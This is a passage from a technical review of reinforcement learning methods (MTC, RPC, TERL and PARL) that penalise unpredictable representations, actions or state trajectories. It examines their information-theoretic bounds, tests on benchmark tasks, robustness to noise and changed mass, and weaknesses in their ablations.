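Total correlation itself is never negative, so the bound gives no information about its size. You et al. acknowledge this but argue that a bound that is useless for estimation can still help with training, much as subtracting a constant from the objective leaves the best policy unchanged. But the amount lost in the last step is not constant. For the representations, it is $\sum_t I(s_{t+1};z_{t+1})$, the information that each state gives about its own code, which changes as training updates the encoder.

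Four binary codes show the consequence. The table assumes a perfect predictor and leaves out the actions.

| Behaviour of the code | Total correlation | Lost in the last step | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Strict alternation, random start | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin flips by the encoder | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Copying a new random sensor bit | 0 bits | 3 bits | −3 bits |

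Total correlation ranks alternation first and the other three equal, while the bound ranks copying last and the other three equal. The bound therefore lacks the preference for behaviour that is both varied and consistent, which distinguishes total correlation from low entropy. It only penalises information not predicted from the history, much as RPC does.

*Rollout Total Correlation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses total correlation to train representations for agents that see camera images, describes the same weakness. A constant code brings this kind of KL term to zero without representing anything. The paper's method, ROTOC, therefore adds a contrastive term that requires a network to pick out the true next representation from a set of others, which is impossible if all codes are the same. MTC has no such term, so only the task reward keeps the encoder from discarding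 all information. This may be enough, since a walking robot with a constant code could not balance, but it means the variety in MTC's behaviour comes from the task, not the regulariser.

MTC's action model receives $z_t$, which the policy also acts on, so it could copy the policy and bring the action term to zero for any behaviour. SPAC avoids this weakness by predicting from past actions alone. In MTC, the penalty for passing random sensor bits to the motors therefore has to come from the state term, because the bits must pass through the encoder first.

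### The modified reward and the target

The bound is a sum over time steps, so MTC can add it to the reward:

$$r^*=r+\alpha\Big(\log\frac{q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})}{f(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})}+\log\frac{q_\chi(a_t\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big).$$

SAC's critic learns from $r^*$ as it would from any other reward. A single further objective trains the policy, the encoder and both predictors, bringing the predictions and the outputs of the encoder and policy closer to each other. The term $-\alpha\log\pi$ in $r^*$ rewards randomness in the policy, in addition to SAC's own bonus with weight $\beta$. MTC therefore tunes the sum $\alpha+\beta$ directly.

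The predictors learn from the replay buffer, which includes experience from older versions of the policy. You et al. note that this departs slightly from their derivation and may widen the gap in the bound. The modified reward also shifts as the predictors learn. They observed no instability from this, although a shifting reward is one possible reason for SPAC's poor results.

Although the reward depends on the history, the policy takes only the current state as input. On Finger Spin, in which a robot finger spins an object, giving MTC's policy access to the history barely changed its return (986 against 985). It did not help plain SAC either (951 against 955), so access to the history alone does not explain MTC's higher return.

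The designer does not choose the weight $\alpha$ but a target $I_p$ for the average value of the bracket in $r^*$. Training minimises

$$L(\alpha)=\alpha\Big(\log\frac{q_\eta\,q_\chi}{f\,\pi}-I_p\Big)$$

with respect to $\alpha$. Suppose the target is −5 nats per step and the current average is −6. The difference is −1, so raising $\alpha$ lowers $L$, and the penalty becomes stronger. Once the average rises above the target, $\alpha$ shrinks again. A target closer to zero is therefore stricter.

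You et al. tuned the target by task, using −0.5 nats for Cheetah Run, Hopper Stand and Walker Stand, and −7 nats for the other five. If the action term is negligible, these targets allow about 0.7 and 10 bits of new information per step. The looser target matches the highest limit in RPC's HalfCheetah experiment.

As in RPC, the weight $\alpha$ starts at $10^{-6}$. The optimiser adjusts $\log \alpha$ with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, so $\alpha$ needs roughly 90,000 updates to reach $10^{-2}$.

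### Robust Predictable Control as a special case

You and colleagues derive RPC from the same starting point by choosing a simpler model of the trajectory:

$$q'=p(z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(a_t)\,q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

This model predicts each representation from only the previous step and knows nothing about an action except how often it occurs. In the second step of the derivation, the action part becomes $\log\big(p(a_t)/p(a_t)\big)=0$ and drops out. Replacing $p(z_{t+1})$ with the encoder's density leaves

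$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log f(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

If $m$ is the model and $\phi$ is the encoder, this is the same term that Eysenbach and colleagues add to the reward. RPC's limit also corresponds to MTC's target with the sign reversed, so a limit of 0.3 bits per observation would be a target $I_p$ of about −0.2 nats.

The derivation holds whether or not representations influence later states, so it avoids the disputed claim about mutual information. But the justification it gives RPC is no stronger than MTC's, because the result is again a bound that cannot exceed zero.

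MTC differs from RPC in using a longer history and an action model. To see what the history can add, suppose the codes follow the cycle A, A, B, B and the action does not reveal the position in the cycle. After either code, a one-step model assigns equal probability to A and B, so RPC's penalty is 1 bit per step. A model that uses the last two codes predicts the sequence perfectly. However, RPC's encoder can avoid the penalty by using a different code for each of the four positions in the cycle. A simulated robot's state normally includes positions and velocities, so the encoder can usually identify the robot's current point in its gait. The history should therefore, in principle, matter less than it appears to from the equations, although it may make learning easier.

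ROTOC gives some indirect evidence that looking beyond one step helps. Its bound covers single transitions, but training on two or three consecutive transitions instead of isolated ones made its representations easier to predict several steps ahead. On a pole swing-up task with rare rewards, the return rose from about 700 to about 800 with the same amount of data per update.

### Returns on eight tasks

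The main experiment covered eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 20 training runs per method and a million steps per run. The table shows mean returns, with 90% confidence intervals for MTC and SAC. The RPC results are from You and colleagues' own version, which uses the same SAC code as MTC.

| Task | MTC | SAC | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 184 ± 24 | 154 ± 29 | 132 | 100 |
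| Hopper Stand | 933 ± 12 | 683 ± 114 | 568 | 593 |
| Finger Spin | 985 ± 2 | 955 ± 18 | 869 | 805 |
| Walker Walk | 967 ± 2 | 962 ± 7 | 940 | 939 |
| Cheetah Run | 874 ± 21 | 811 ± 36 | 772 | 787 |
| Quadruped Walk | 944 ± 5 | 738 ± 93 | 842 | 595 |
| Walker Run | 790 ± 9 | 767 ± 13 | 778 | 732 |
| Walker Stand | 983 ± 2 | 985 ± 2 | 980 | 977 |

MTC had a higher mean than SAC on seven tasks, and on five of them the intervals do not overlap. Three quarters of its total lead comes from Hopper Stand and Quadruped Walk. SAC's wide intervals on these two tasks suggest that only some of its runs learned the task, whereas nearly all of MTC's did. The main benefit of MTC may therefore be more reliable learning.

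The target for Quadruped Walk was loose, at −7 nats, so the gain did not require a strict limit on information. You et al. tuned the target and history length for MTC and the information limit for RPC. They ran LZ-SAC with the settings its inventors had published, and SAC with the same basic settings as MTC.

You et al. also tested MTC on six tasks with camera images, with five runs each. MTC had the highest mean return on five of them. On the sixth, catching a ball in a cup, RPC had the highest mean return, 964 compared with 956 for MTC.

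### Noise and changed mass

You et al. tested the robustness of the trained policies from all eight tasks, with 30 test episodes per run. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10 to the observations, added noise of up to 0.20 to the actions, or multiplied the body mass by factors from 0.25 to 1.75. They then divided each return by the best method's mean return on that task and averaged the results over the tasks.

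MTC had the highest average under both observation noise and action noise, including the strongest action noise. For changes in mass, MTC has a reported lead only when the changes are small.

These averages reflect both robustness and how well each policy performs without disturbance. Applying the same scaling to the returns in the table above gives MTC 1.00 without any disturbance, SAC about 0.90 and RPC about 0.87. MTC would therefore stay ahead even if every method lost the same share of its return. You et al. acknowledge this problem and add that the same amount of noise can affect a policy differently if it starts from a lower return.

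They therefore repeated the tests on Walker Stand, where MTC, RPC, LZ-SAC and SAC all have returns between 977 and 985 without disturbances. They raised the observation noise to 0.5, the action noise to 1.0 and the mass to about twice its normal value. MTC had a higher return than the others under strong disturbances of all three kinds. Because the undisturbed returns are nearly equal, this also means MTC kept a larger share of its original return, which is better evidence of robustness than the eight-task average. However, it comes from a single task, in which the robot only has to stay upright.

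### Compressed file size and prediction error

To test whether MTC's behaviour is more regular, You and colleagues compressed recorded trajectories. They rounded every state and action to one decimal place, saved 1,000 steps to a file and compressed it with bzip2, a general-purpose compression program. Without rounding, the random final digits would have dominated the file size. They recorded 30 trajectories per training run and divided each file size by the largest file size for that task. MTC's files were the smallest on average, ahead of RPC, LZ-SAC and SAC.

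Unlike the entropy of single actions, file size depends on the order of events. It also gives LZ-SAC no special advantage, since that method trained with a different compressor and on actions alone. But the measure has three weaknesses:

- It rewards stillness. A robot that never moves produces the smallest file of all, although its total correlation is zero. A small file therefore shows low variety or high regularity, without showing which.
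- It mostly reflects the states. In Finger Spin, nine of the eleven recorded numbers at each step describe the state and only two are actions.
- Rounding affects the numbers unequally. A joint angle that varies by a few hundredths becomes constant, while a velocity between −10 and 10 keeps about 200 levels.

A second test measured how well a newly trained network could predict an action several steps ahead from the current action alone. The table shows the prediction errors on Finger Spin as negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

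| Steps ahead | MTC | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1.53 | 1.57 |

At ten steps, MTC's error is less than half of SAC's. RPC achieves 90% of that improvement without an action model and with only one step of history, so most of the added predictability on this task seems to come from the part the two methods share.

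This kind of error also falls when a policy varies its actions less. For Finger Spin, however, You and colleagues plotted the states and actions, and MTC's curves are clearly cyclical. MTC also had the lowest errors on a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, with −3.35 at ten steps compared with −1.7 for SAC and 0.17 for RPC. The errors can be negative because the network predicts probability densities, which can exceed 1.

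### Manipulation tasks and distractor inputs

Most robot arm tasks don't repeat the same motion as a gait does, so You et al. trained MTC, RPC and SAC on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and tested the policies under three disturbances with 20 runs each. The table shows the success rates of MTC, RPC and SAC, in that order, on four tasks, followed by the average over all eight.

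| Task | Action noise 2.0 | Mass × 1.75 | Observation noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a handle sideways | 0.98 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.74 / 0.69 |
| Open a drawer | 0.60 / 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.18 / 0.13 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.24 / 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.24 / 0.16 |
| Slide a plate back | 0.71 / 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.46 |
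| Average of all eight | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.28 / 0.27 |

MTC had the highest average in all three tests, but not on every task. On the button task, SAC and RPC did better than MTC under action noise and with the heavier mass, though the intervals overlap. On the plate task, SAC clearly beat MTC under observation noise, which is the disturbance where a penalty on new information should help most. You and colleagues describe MTC as only comparable to the other methods under observation noise. On two other tasks, inserting a peg and pushing an object back, no method succeeded at all under observation noise.

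MTC's largest leads may not reflect robustness. Across the three disturbances, SAC succeeded in 62% to 69% of episodes on the handle task and 13% to 21% on the drawer task. If noise and mass had caused the failures, the rates for each task would probably differ more. A simpler explanation is that some SAC runs had not learned the task after 500,000 steps, and MTC's runs had learned it more often. The table of disturbed results can't confirm this because it doesn't include success rates without disturbances.

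The distractor test added randomly changing inputs to Walker Stand that were unrelated to the robot, its actions or the reward. MTC earned more reward than RPC and SAC over ten runs. The distractors were present throughout training, so the test measures whether an agent can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, not whether its policy withstands a disturbance that was absent from training. MTC's penalty suits this test because it reduces the agent's reward at every step for passing on an unpredictable input.

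Agents can gain this kind of resistance without behaving predictably. ROTOC encourages exploration with a bonus for transitions that are hard to predict, the opposite of MTC's reward. When its agent trained on images with noisy backgrounds, its return on the pole task with rare rewards was 768, close to the 793 it reached with clean images. On Cheetah Run, however, its return was only 332 with noisy backgrounds, compared with 570 with clean images.

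### A stricter target on Walker Stand

Comparisons between algorithms don't show whether the result came from the penalty or some other difference. You et al. therefore varied only the target when they trained MTC on Walker Stand, with 20 runs each at −5, −3 and −1 nats.

As the target became stricter, the compressed files shrank considerably, and robustness to observation noise, action noise and changed mass improved. The return without disturbances stayed the same, which rules out a better starting policy as the explanation. This is the closest the MTC experiments come to a dose-response test. RPC's tests on the Ant also varied the strength of the penalty, but there the stricter limit reduced performance somewhat, so robustness and skill changed together.

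The experiment does not show that regular behaviour causes the robustness. A stricter target also makes the encoder pass on less information about each new state. An encoder that ignores more of its input would produce steadier motion and react less to sensor noise, so the encoder could account for both the smaller files and the robustness to observation noise. This explanation fits the results for action noise and mass less well, because a policy that reacted weakly did worse in both cases in the earlier balancing example. MTC may have found a more stable stance, from which the robot needs fewer corrections.

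Standing is also a favourable task for such a test, because a nearly motionless robot can earn almost the full return. On a running task, a stricter target might reduce reward, as stronger smoothing did on Ant in the L2C2-v2 experiments.

### The weight on the action term

You et al. tested what the action model contributes by comparing MTC with plain SAC and with MTC-NoA, a version without the action term. On Walker Stand, MTC outperformed the other two under observation noise and under large changes in mass. Under action noise, it matched MTC-NoA and clearly outperformed SAC. On Cheetah Run, MTC outperformed the other two under action noise and changed mass, and performed about as well as they did under observation noise. The researchers conclude that learning to predict actions improves robustness.

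Their list of settings is hard to square with this conclusion. In practice, MTC does not simply add the state part $\tilde C_z$ and the action part $\tilde C_a$ of the bound but uses a weighted average,

$$(1-m)\,\tilde C_z+m\,\tilde C_a,$$

which is still a lower bound because each part is one by itself. The listed value of $m$ is $10^{-6}$, or $10^{-4}$ for the tasks with camera images. Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and that the action model misses by 10 nats at every step. The action term then lowers the return by 0.01 over an episode of 1,000 steps, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. The same error in the state term would cost 10,000. A larger $\alpha$ doesn't help, because it multiplies both parts.

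At this weight, MTC and MTC-NoA should behave almost identically. The ablation may have used a larger $m$ than the one listed, or the listed value may be a misprint. Removing the action term may also have changed something else, such as the weight on the policy's randomness, since $-\alpha\log\pi$ belongs to that term. The difference could also be due to chance, because the ablation's six comparisons come from only two sets of trained policies, one per task, and a lucky set would look better in several tests at once. The released code should show the weight that the training runs used.

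If $10^{-6}$ is correct, the tested version of MTC hardly regularised actions directly. In that case, it was close to RPC with an eight-step history and a separately tuned target, and any gain in action consistency came through the representations. The paper does not test history length separately, so it is unclear whether the longer history or the tuning explains MTC's advantage over RPC. The evidence for the state term is firmer, because MTC-NoA, which has only that term, was more robust overall than SAC on both tasks.

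## Trajectory entropy, which penalises actions that are hard to predict from the agent's representations

MTC penalises unpredicted representations and, with a very small weight, unpredicted actions. Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning (TERL) keeps only the penalty on actions. Bang You and colleagues, two of whom also developed MTC, released TERL as a preprint in May 2025. As of December 2025, dblp's list of Bang You's publications included no published version.

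TERL is a response to RPC and SPAC. You et al. argue that RPC lowers the return by restricting how much information about the state a policy can use, and they object that SPAC's predictor ignores the state. TERL does not limit how much information the policy uses. Its penalty depends only on how well a model can predict the actions from the agent's representations.

### The conditional entropy and its upper bound

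The policy acts on a representation $z_t=e(s_t)$ with 30 coordinates. Unlike the encoders in RPC and MTC, TERL's is deterministic, and the agent pays nothing for the information that passes through it. TERL maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\alpha\,\mathcal H(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T}),$$

where the trajectory entropy is

$$\mathcal H(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})\big].$$

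This is the amount of information someone would need to record all the actions if they already had the whole sequence of representations. As with the entropy bound in the first section, You and colleagues replace the unknown $p$ with a learned model $q$:

$$\mathcal H(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})\;\le\;-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})\big].$$

They then split the model into one prediction per step,

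$$q(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}q_\psi(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1}),$$

which gives the modified reward

$$r^*=r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\log q_\psi(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1}).$$

The model "predicts" an action only after the robot has taken it, because it needs $z_{t+1}$. It infers which action led from one state to the next, as what roboticists call an inverse dynamics model does. A high bonus therefore does not mean that an observer could have forecast the action.

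SAC's critic learns from $r^*$, and a single objective trains the policy, the encoder and the predictor. That objective still contains SAC's bonus for randomness, $-\beta\log\pi$, which counteracts the new term. MTC uses the ratio $\log(q/\pi)$, so a noisier policy incurs no extra penalty as long as the predictor matches it. TERL uses $\log q$ alone, so noise increases the penalty even when the predictor matches the policy. For a motor command with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a predictor with the correct mean and standard deviation still incurs an average penalty of $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ nats per step, and halving $\sigma$ lowers this by 0.69 nats.

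### Erratic actions with zero entropy

You and colleagues reason that actions with a short description, given the representations, are simple and therefore robust. The chain rule of probability exposes a gap in this argument:

$$\mathcal H(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})=\sum_t\mathcal H(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1},z_{1:T})\;\le\;\sum_t\mathcal H(a_t\mid z_t).$$

The inequality holds because extra information never raises the average uncertainty. If the policy is a deterministic function of $z_t$ and the actions are discrete, every term on the right is zero. The trajectory entropy is then zero too, however erratic the actions are, even for the policy from the earlier examples that copies random sensor bits. Saanum and colleagues rely on the same fact when they measure how much information their agents use. After switching off a policy's randomness, they set the entropy of its actions given the state to zero.

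Random policies can also escape the penalty. If the encoder preserves the full state, each term simplifies to

$$\mathcal H(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1},z_{1:T})=\mathcal H(a_t\mid z_t)-I(a_t;z_{t+1}\mid z_t).$$

The last term is the information that the next representation gives about the action. If a robot flips a coin to decide whether to step left or right, its new position shows how the coin fell, so recording the action as well adds no information. The table compares the long-run entropy per step of a binary action, with and without knowledge of the representations.

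| Behaviour | Given past actions only | Given the representations |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Copying a new random sensor bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin flips that visibly move the robot | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin flips with no visible effect | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The exact objective penalises only randomness that cannot be detected from the next state, so it gives the same penalty to a steady gait and to a policy that passes sensor noise straight to the motors.

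Motor commands are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. It keeps falling as the policy becomes less noisy or as the next state reveals the action more precisely, and neither change requires the robot to repeat its movements. The physics in the DeepMind Control Suite are deterministic apart from the starting state, as Saanum and colleagues note, so the next state can in principle reveal a great deal about the action.

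### Where a preference for regular gaits could come from

Any pressure towards regular gaits must therefore come from differences between the practical algorithm and the exact objective. The predictor is the most likely source. It is a three-layer network with 256 units per hidden layer, and the bonus depends on what this network learns.

Suppose the state is a single number $x$. Policy A sets the command to $0.5x$. Policy B sets it to 1 if the third decimal digit of $x$ is even and to −1 if it is odd. Both are deterministic, so the exact objective does not favour A. But a small network soon learns to predict A's commands, say to within a typical error of 0.1, while it can do little better than guess B's. A then earns about 2.3 nats more per step. Preferring A would also protect against sensor noise, because an error of 0.001 is enough to reverse B's command.

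The predictor also trains more on states that the robot visits often. Because the critic's value estimates include future bonuses, the policy can learn to collect larger bonuses by returning to familiar states, as a periodic gait does.

The encoder can undo much of this. Training adjusts it to make the actions easier to predict, and it can easily do that by writing the intended command into the representation. The robots in the experiments have between 4 and 21 motors, so 30 coordinates are enough to hold a command for each motor. The predictor could then copy the command, and B would be penalised no more than A without any change in behaviour.

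Lower policy noise is another possible route to tidier trajectories. If the predictor matches the policy exactly and makes no use of the next state, the two information terms in the objective combine to

$$\alpha\log\pi-\beta\log\pi=-(\beta-\alpha)\log\pi,$$

which is plain SAC with a slightly lower temperature. SAC normally tunes its temperature to hold the average entropy at a target, however, and TERL's settings include a learning rate for the temperature, so this tuning would probably cancel most of the effect. It is also unclear that less randomness in training would help, given that *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds the most likely actions of entropy-regularised policies robust to action noise.

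None of the TERL experiments separates these explanations. Training with the same encoder but $\alpha=0$ would isolate the effect of the penalty. Holding the policy's noise fixed would rule out the temperature effect. Saanum and colleagues addressed that effect for LZ-SAC by also testing SAC with a weaker incentive for randomness. Using a much larger predictor would show whether the regularity depends on the predictor's limits. It would also help to measure how well a new model can forecast a TERL policy's actions several steps ahead from the current action alone, as *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* did for MTC.

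### Returns on six tasks

You et al. trained TERL on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and on H1 Walk, a HumanoidBench task in which a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid has to walk. They trained each method 20 times on each task, for a million steps per run. The table gives mean returns with 90% confidence intervals.

| Task | Motors | TERL | SAC | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 19 | 137 ± 19 | 85 ± 17 | 26 ± 5 | 5 ± 1 |
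| Hopper Stand | 4 | 920 ± 19 | 683 ± 114 | 568 ± 96 | 593 ± 88 |
| Walker Walk | 6 | 972 ± 2 | 962 ± 7 | 940 ± 21 | 939 ± 26 |
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 842 ± 31 | 811 ± 36 | 772 ± 57 | 787 ± 17 |
| Humanoid Walk | 21 | 479 ± 52 | 317 ± 93 | 53 ± 48 | 1 ± 0 |
| Quadruped Walk | 12 | 918 ± 26 | 738 ± 93 | 842 ± 77 | 595 ± 110 |

TERL had the highest mean on every task, and its interval overlaps with SAC's only on Cheetah Run. The humanoid results stand out because RPC and LZ-SAC barely learned to walk on those tasks. MTC had a higher mean than TERL on three of the four tasks that their experiments share, and TERL's mean was 5 points higher on the fourth, Walker Walk.

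You et al. treat SAC as TERL with $\alpha=0$ and conclude that minimising trajectory entropy helps the agent learn. This is hard to accept because the penalty is so small. They set $\alpha$ to $10^{-4}$ on Walker Walk and $10^{-5}$ on the other tasks. At $10^{-5}$, the difference of 2.3 nats between policies A and B is worth 0.02 points per motor over 1,000 steps, or about half a point for a humanoid with 21 motors. TERL's lead on Humanoid Walk is 162 points. SAC's bonus for randomness starts with a weight of 0.1, which is 10,000 times as large as the penalty's. That weight changes during training, so the ratio may narrow later, and even a tiny penalty can occasionally lead a training run to a different gait. Still, one would want to see a comparison in which only $\alpha$ changes.

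TERL probably differs from its SAC baseline in more than the penalty, so its gain over SAC could come partly from the architecture or the training schedule. The scores of SAC, RPC and LZ-SAC on the four shared tasks match those in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, as do nearly all the confidence intervals, which suggests that both papers used the same runs. The MTC paper describes its SAC baseline as a standard public implementation and mentions no encoder, but TERL adds a three-layer encoder in front of the policy. TERL's listed settings also update the policy every second step, whereas MTC and its SAC baseline updated it every step. An encoder does not guarantee a gain, since RPC has one too and scored below SAC on five of the six tasks, but RPC's encoder is noisy and works under an information limit.

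### Retention under noise and changed mass

For the robustness tests, You and colleagues ran 30 episodes per trained policy on all six tasks. They report retention directly, and some of their results follow, in per cent.

| Disturbance | TERL | RPC | SAC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise 0.02 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Observation noise 0.06 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 78.1 |
| Observation noise 0.10 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
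| Action noise 0.10 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 94.1 |
| Action noise 0.20 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.9 |
| Action noise 0.30 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 68.4 |
| Mass × 0.5 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| Mass × 0.75 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| Mass × 1.25 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Mass × 1.5 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 78.6 |

Under noise, TERL and SAC kept almost the same share of their return. TERL's lead never exceeded 2.2 percentage points for observation noise or 1.4 for action noise, and the percentages have no error bars. At the highest level of either kind of noise, RPC kept slightly more of its return than TERL. The plots of return show much wider gaps, but most of each gap was present without noise. For example, at an observation noise of 0.04, TERL scored 0.92 and SAC 0.72, down from about 0.80 without noise, on a scale where the best undisturbed method scores 1.

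The difference was clearer under changed mass, where TERL was ahead of SAC by 2.3 to 7.1 points and ahead of RPC by 1.0 to 2.5. If TERL worked by teaching the policy to ignore irrelevant input, it should do best against sensor noise, so this pattern does not suggest that it works that way. The pattern fits the analysis that nothing in the objective discourages the policy from reacting to its observations. TERL's advantage under changed mass may come only from better-trained policies, since many of SAC's runs seem to have only partly learned Hopper Stand or Humanoid Walk.

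The averages also weight the tasks differently for each method. The published numbers match a calculation that scales the returns, averages them over all tasks, and then divides the disturbed average by the undisturbed one, so a task on which a method scored almost nothing hardly affects its retention. The two humanoids contribute a third of TERL's undisturbed average but only about 8% of RPC's. If humanoids fall over more easily than the other robots, the table understates TERL's robustness relative to RPC. Calculating retention separately for each task would show whether it does.

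### File size and the strength of the penalty

You and colleagues attribute TERL's robustness to its regular behaviour. Their plots show TERL's gait in Walker Walk cycling through four phases: the robot brings its legs together, lifts the left leg, moves forward and then moves the right leg. The gaits of RPC and LZ-SAC repeat less clearly, and SAC's is the most erratic. They also rounded the recorded states and actions and compressed them with bzip2, as in the MTC experiments. TERL's files were the smallest on average over the five Control Suite tasks. They left out H1 Walk because its episodes vary in length.

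To link this regularity to the penalty, they trained TERL on Walker Walk at three strengths, with 20 runs each:

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Relative file size |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (used in the main experiment) | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |

The files halved in size only when the weight was 100 times that used in the main Walker Walk experiment and 1,000 times that used on all other tasks. Raising the main weight tenfold changed file size by 2%, which is about the size of the uncertainty. There was no run at $\alpha=0$, so a very weak penalty could already have some effect, which then levels off until the penalty becomes much stronger. The simpler explanation is that the penalty hardly influenced behaviour in the main experiments and that TERL's files were smaller than SAC's for some other reason.

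At 0.01 the penalty clearly has an effect. The difference between policies A and B amounts to 23 points per motor, or 138 points for the Walker's six motors, which is enough to compete with the task reward. But the paper doesn't report return or robustness at this setting. The robot might have found a cleaner gait, moved less, or acted with less random noise, any of which would shrink the files. MTC's experiment with stricter targets on Walker Stand is more informative because it measured return and robustness as well as file size.

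### Unpredictable tasks and the choice of $\alpha$

You et al. acknowledge that a preference for predictable behaviour can hurt in tasks that require unpredictability, such as poker. This is certainly a problem for SPAC-like methods, which predict actions from the past. It is less clearly a problem for TERL. The next state includes the player's bet, so a predictor given that state can identify the bet, and the exact objective would not penalise random bluffing. A practical predictor might still penalise it if the encoder left the bet out of the representation.

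They see more promise in settings where people work alongside a robot. The use of $z_{t+1}$ matters there too, because people have to anticipate the robot's next movement.

The other limitation they name is the amount of computation needed to choose $\alpha$ by trial and error. They hope to derive $\alpha$ from properties of the task instead, such as the number of state dimensions. Their search covered only $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, and left out the only value at which they showed a marked effect on behaviour.

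## Entropy-rate minimisation, which makes state trajectories predictable to others

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Kober and colleagues, 2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) introduces Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), which penalises unpredictability in the sequence of states. SPAC and LZ-SAC instead reward compressible action sequences. PARL uses states because someone working next to a robot can see where it goes, but not the internal representations from which TERL predicts its actions. The method is meant to make an agent easier for people and other machines to anticipate, and its behaviour easier to check for safety.

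### The entropy rate of a two-state chain

The entropy of a random trajectory normally grows with its length. The entropy rate is the average growth per step under a policy $\pi$:

$$\bar h^\pi=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,H(s_0,\dots,s_T).$$

Once the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the current one. The rate is then a weighted average over states:

$$\bar h^\pi=\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,\ell^\pi(s),\qquad \ell^\pi(s)=-\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\log P_\pi(s'\mid s).$$

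Here $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ follows $s$. The local entropy $\ell^\pi(s)$ measures how uncertain the next state is when the agent is in $s$.

For example, suppose a robot is on either a firm floor or a slippery one. On the firm floor it can try to stay or to cross, and either attempt works 90% of the time. On the slippery floor it ends up on either floor with equal probability, whatever it does. The local entropy is 0.47 bits on the firm floor, whichever it tries, and 1 bit on the slippery floor.

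A robot that always tries to stay spends 5/6 of its time on the firm floor, so its entropy rate is $\tfrac56\times0.47+\tfrac16\times1=0.56$ bits per step. A robot that always tries to cross spends 5/14 of its time there, and its entropy rate is 0.81 bits per step. Each floor is equally random under both policies, so the first robot is more predictable only because it spends less time on the more random floor.

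### A cost that does not depend on the policy

PARL maximises the discounted return minus $k$ times the entropy rate:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]-k\,\bar h^\pi.$$

The entropy rate is a long-run average of $\ell^\pi(s_t)$, so it resembles the average reward per step, which many algorithms can already optimise. However, those algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Local entropy also depends on the policy, because the policy's action probabilities are inside the logarithm.

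Jarne Ornia and colleagues substitute the entropy of the next state after a particular action:

$$c(s,a)=-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This penalty measures the environment's randomness but not the policy's. If a third robot on the firm floor tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or cross, the penalty leaves out the randomness of that choice.

| Policy on the firm floor | Time on the slippery floor | Entropy rate | Average of $c$ |
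|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 17% | 0.56 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Always cross | 64% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.73 bits |

The coin-tossing robot is the least predictable of the three, but the substitute cost ranks it ahead of the robot that always crosses. The substitute omits 0.27 bits, which is the information that the next state gives about the action. TERL's exact objective also leaves this quantity unpenalised.

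Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the substitute still works if the only goal is to minimise entropy. Let $\hat h^\pi$ be the long-run average of $c$. The theory of average rewards guarantees that some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ minimises it. The substitute equals the true rate for deterministic policies and never exceeds it for others, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$\bar h^{\hat\pi}=\hat h^{\hat\pi}\le\hat h^\pi\le\bar h^\pi.$$

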